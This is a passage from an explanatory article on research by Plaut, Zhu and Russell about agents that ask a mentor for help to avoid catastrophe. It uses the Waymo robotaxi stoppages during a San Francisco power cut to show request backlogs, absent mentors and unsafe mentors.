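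Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. Such cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, and Waymo couldn't handle so many requests at once. Nothing in these accounts suggests that learning caused the stoppages, but they are evidence of what happens when agents ask for help and it comes slowly.

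The theorems limit how often one agent asks for help over a long time, but not how many agents ask in the same minute. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute from cars and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that asks now will wait another half hour. A low average rate of requests does little to prevent this, because the same event makes the situation unfamiliar to every car.

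Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and has since changed the rule. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026) that the company can now notify all its cars of a regional power cut, so they don't need to ask about dark traffic lights. This removes both the delay and the check. Judging whether that is a good trade requires knowing how often a remote worker's answer changed what a car did, and Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include that figure. At a public hearing in March 2026, the company also declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

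### When the mentor is absent or wrong

In all the theorems, the mentor responds before the next step. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. The theorems don't cover what a car should do if it can't reach anyone, so designers have to choose a default. A car that has just lost its brakes may be right to stop where it is, but one that can still drive might do better to pull over. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over when it suspended the service.

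Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution without a mentor, for example from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. A person may be more careful about food after serious food poisoning. The researchers' current model doesn't cover this kind of learning, because its agent learns only by asking a mentor.

If the mentor is unsafe, an agent with very low regret may be just as unsafe. Suppose a mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. It has a 99% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps, but almost no chance of avoiding one for 100 million. An agent that matches the mentor over 100 million steps has almost zero regret because both will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that their bounds still limit how quickly such an agent becomes unsafe. They think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always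 safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application if no such mentor exists.

A mentor's mistake can also weaken the Golden Handcuffs agent's protection against repeating that mistake. A larger L preserves more of that protection. If L is 100 times the minimum that the theorem requires for some event, the agent's own policy can't cause any of the first nine occurrences. But the same rule applies to useful events, so mentors might have to demonstrate a good new technique at least nine times before the agent could use it on its own.
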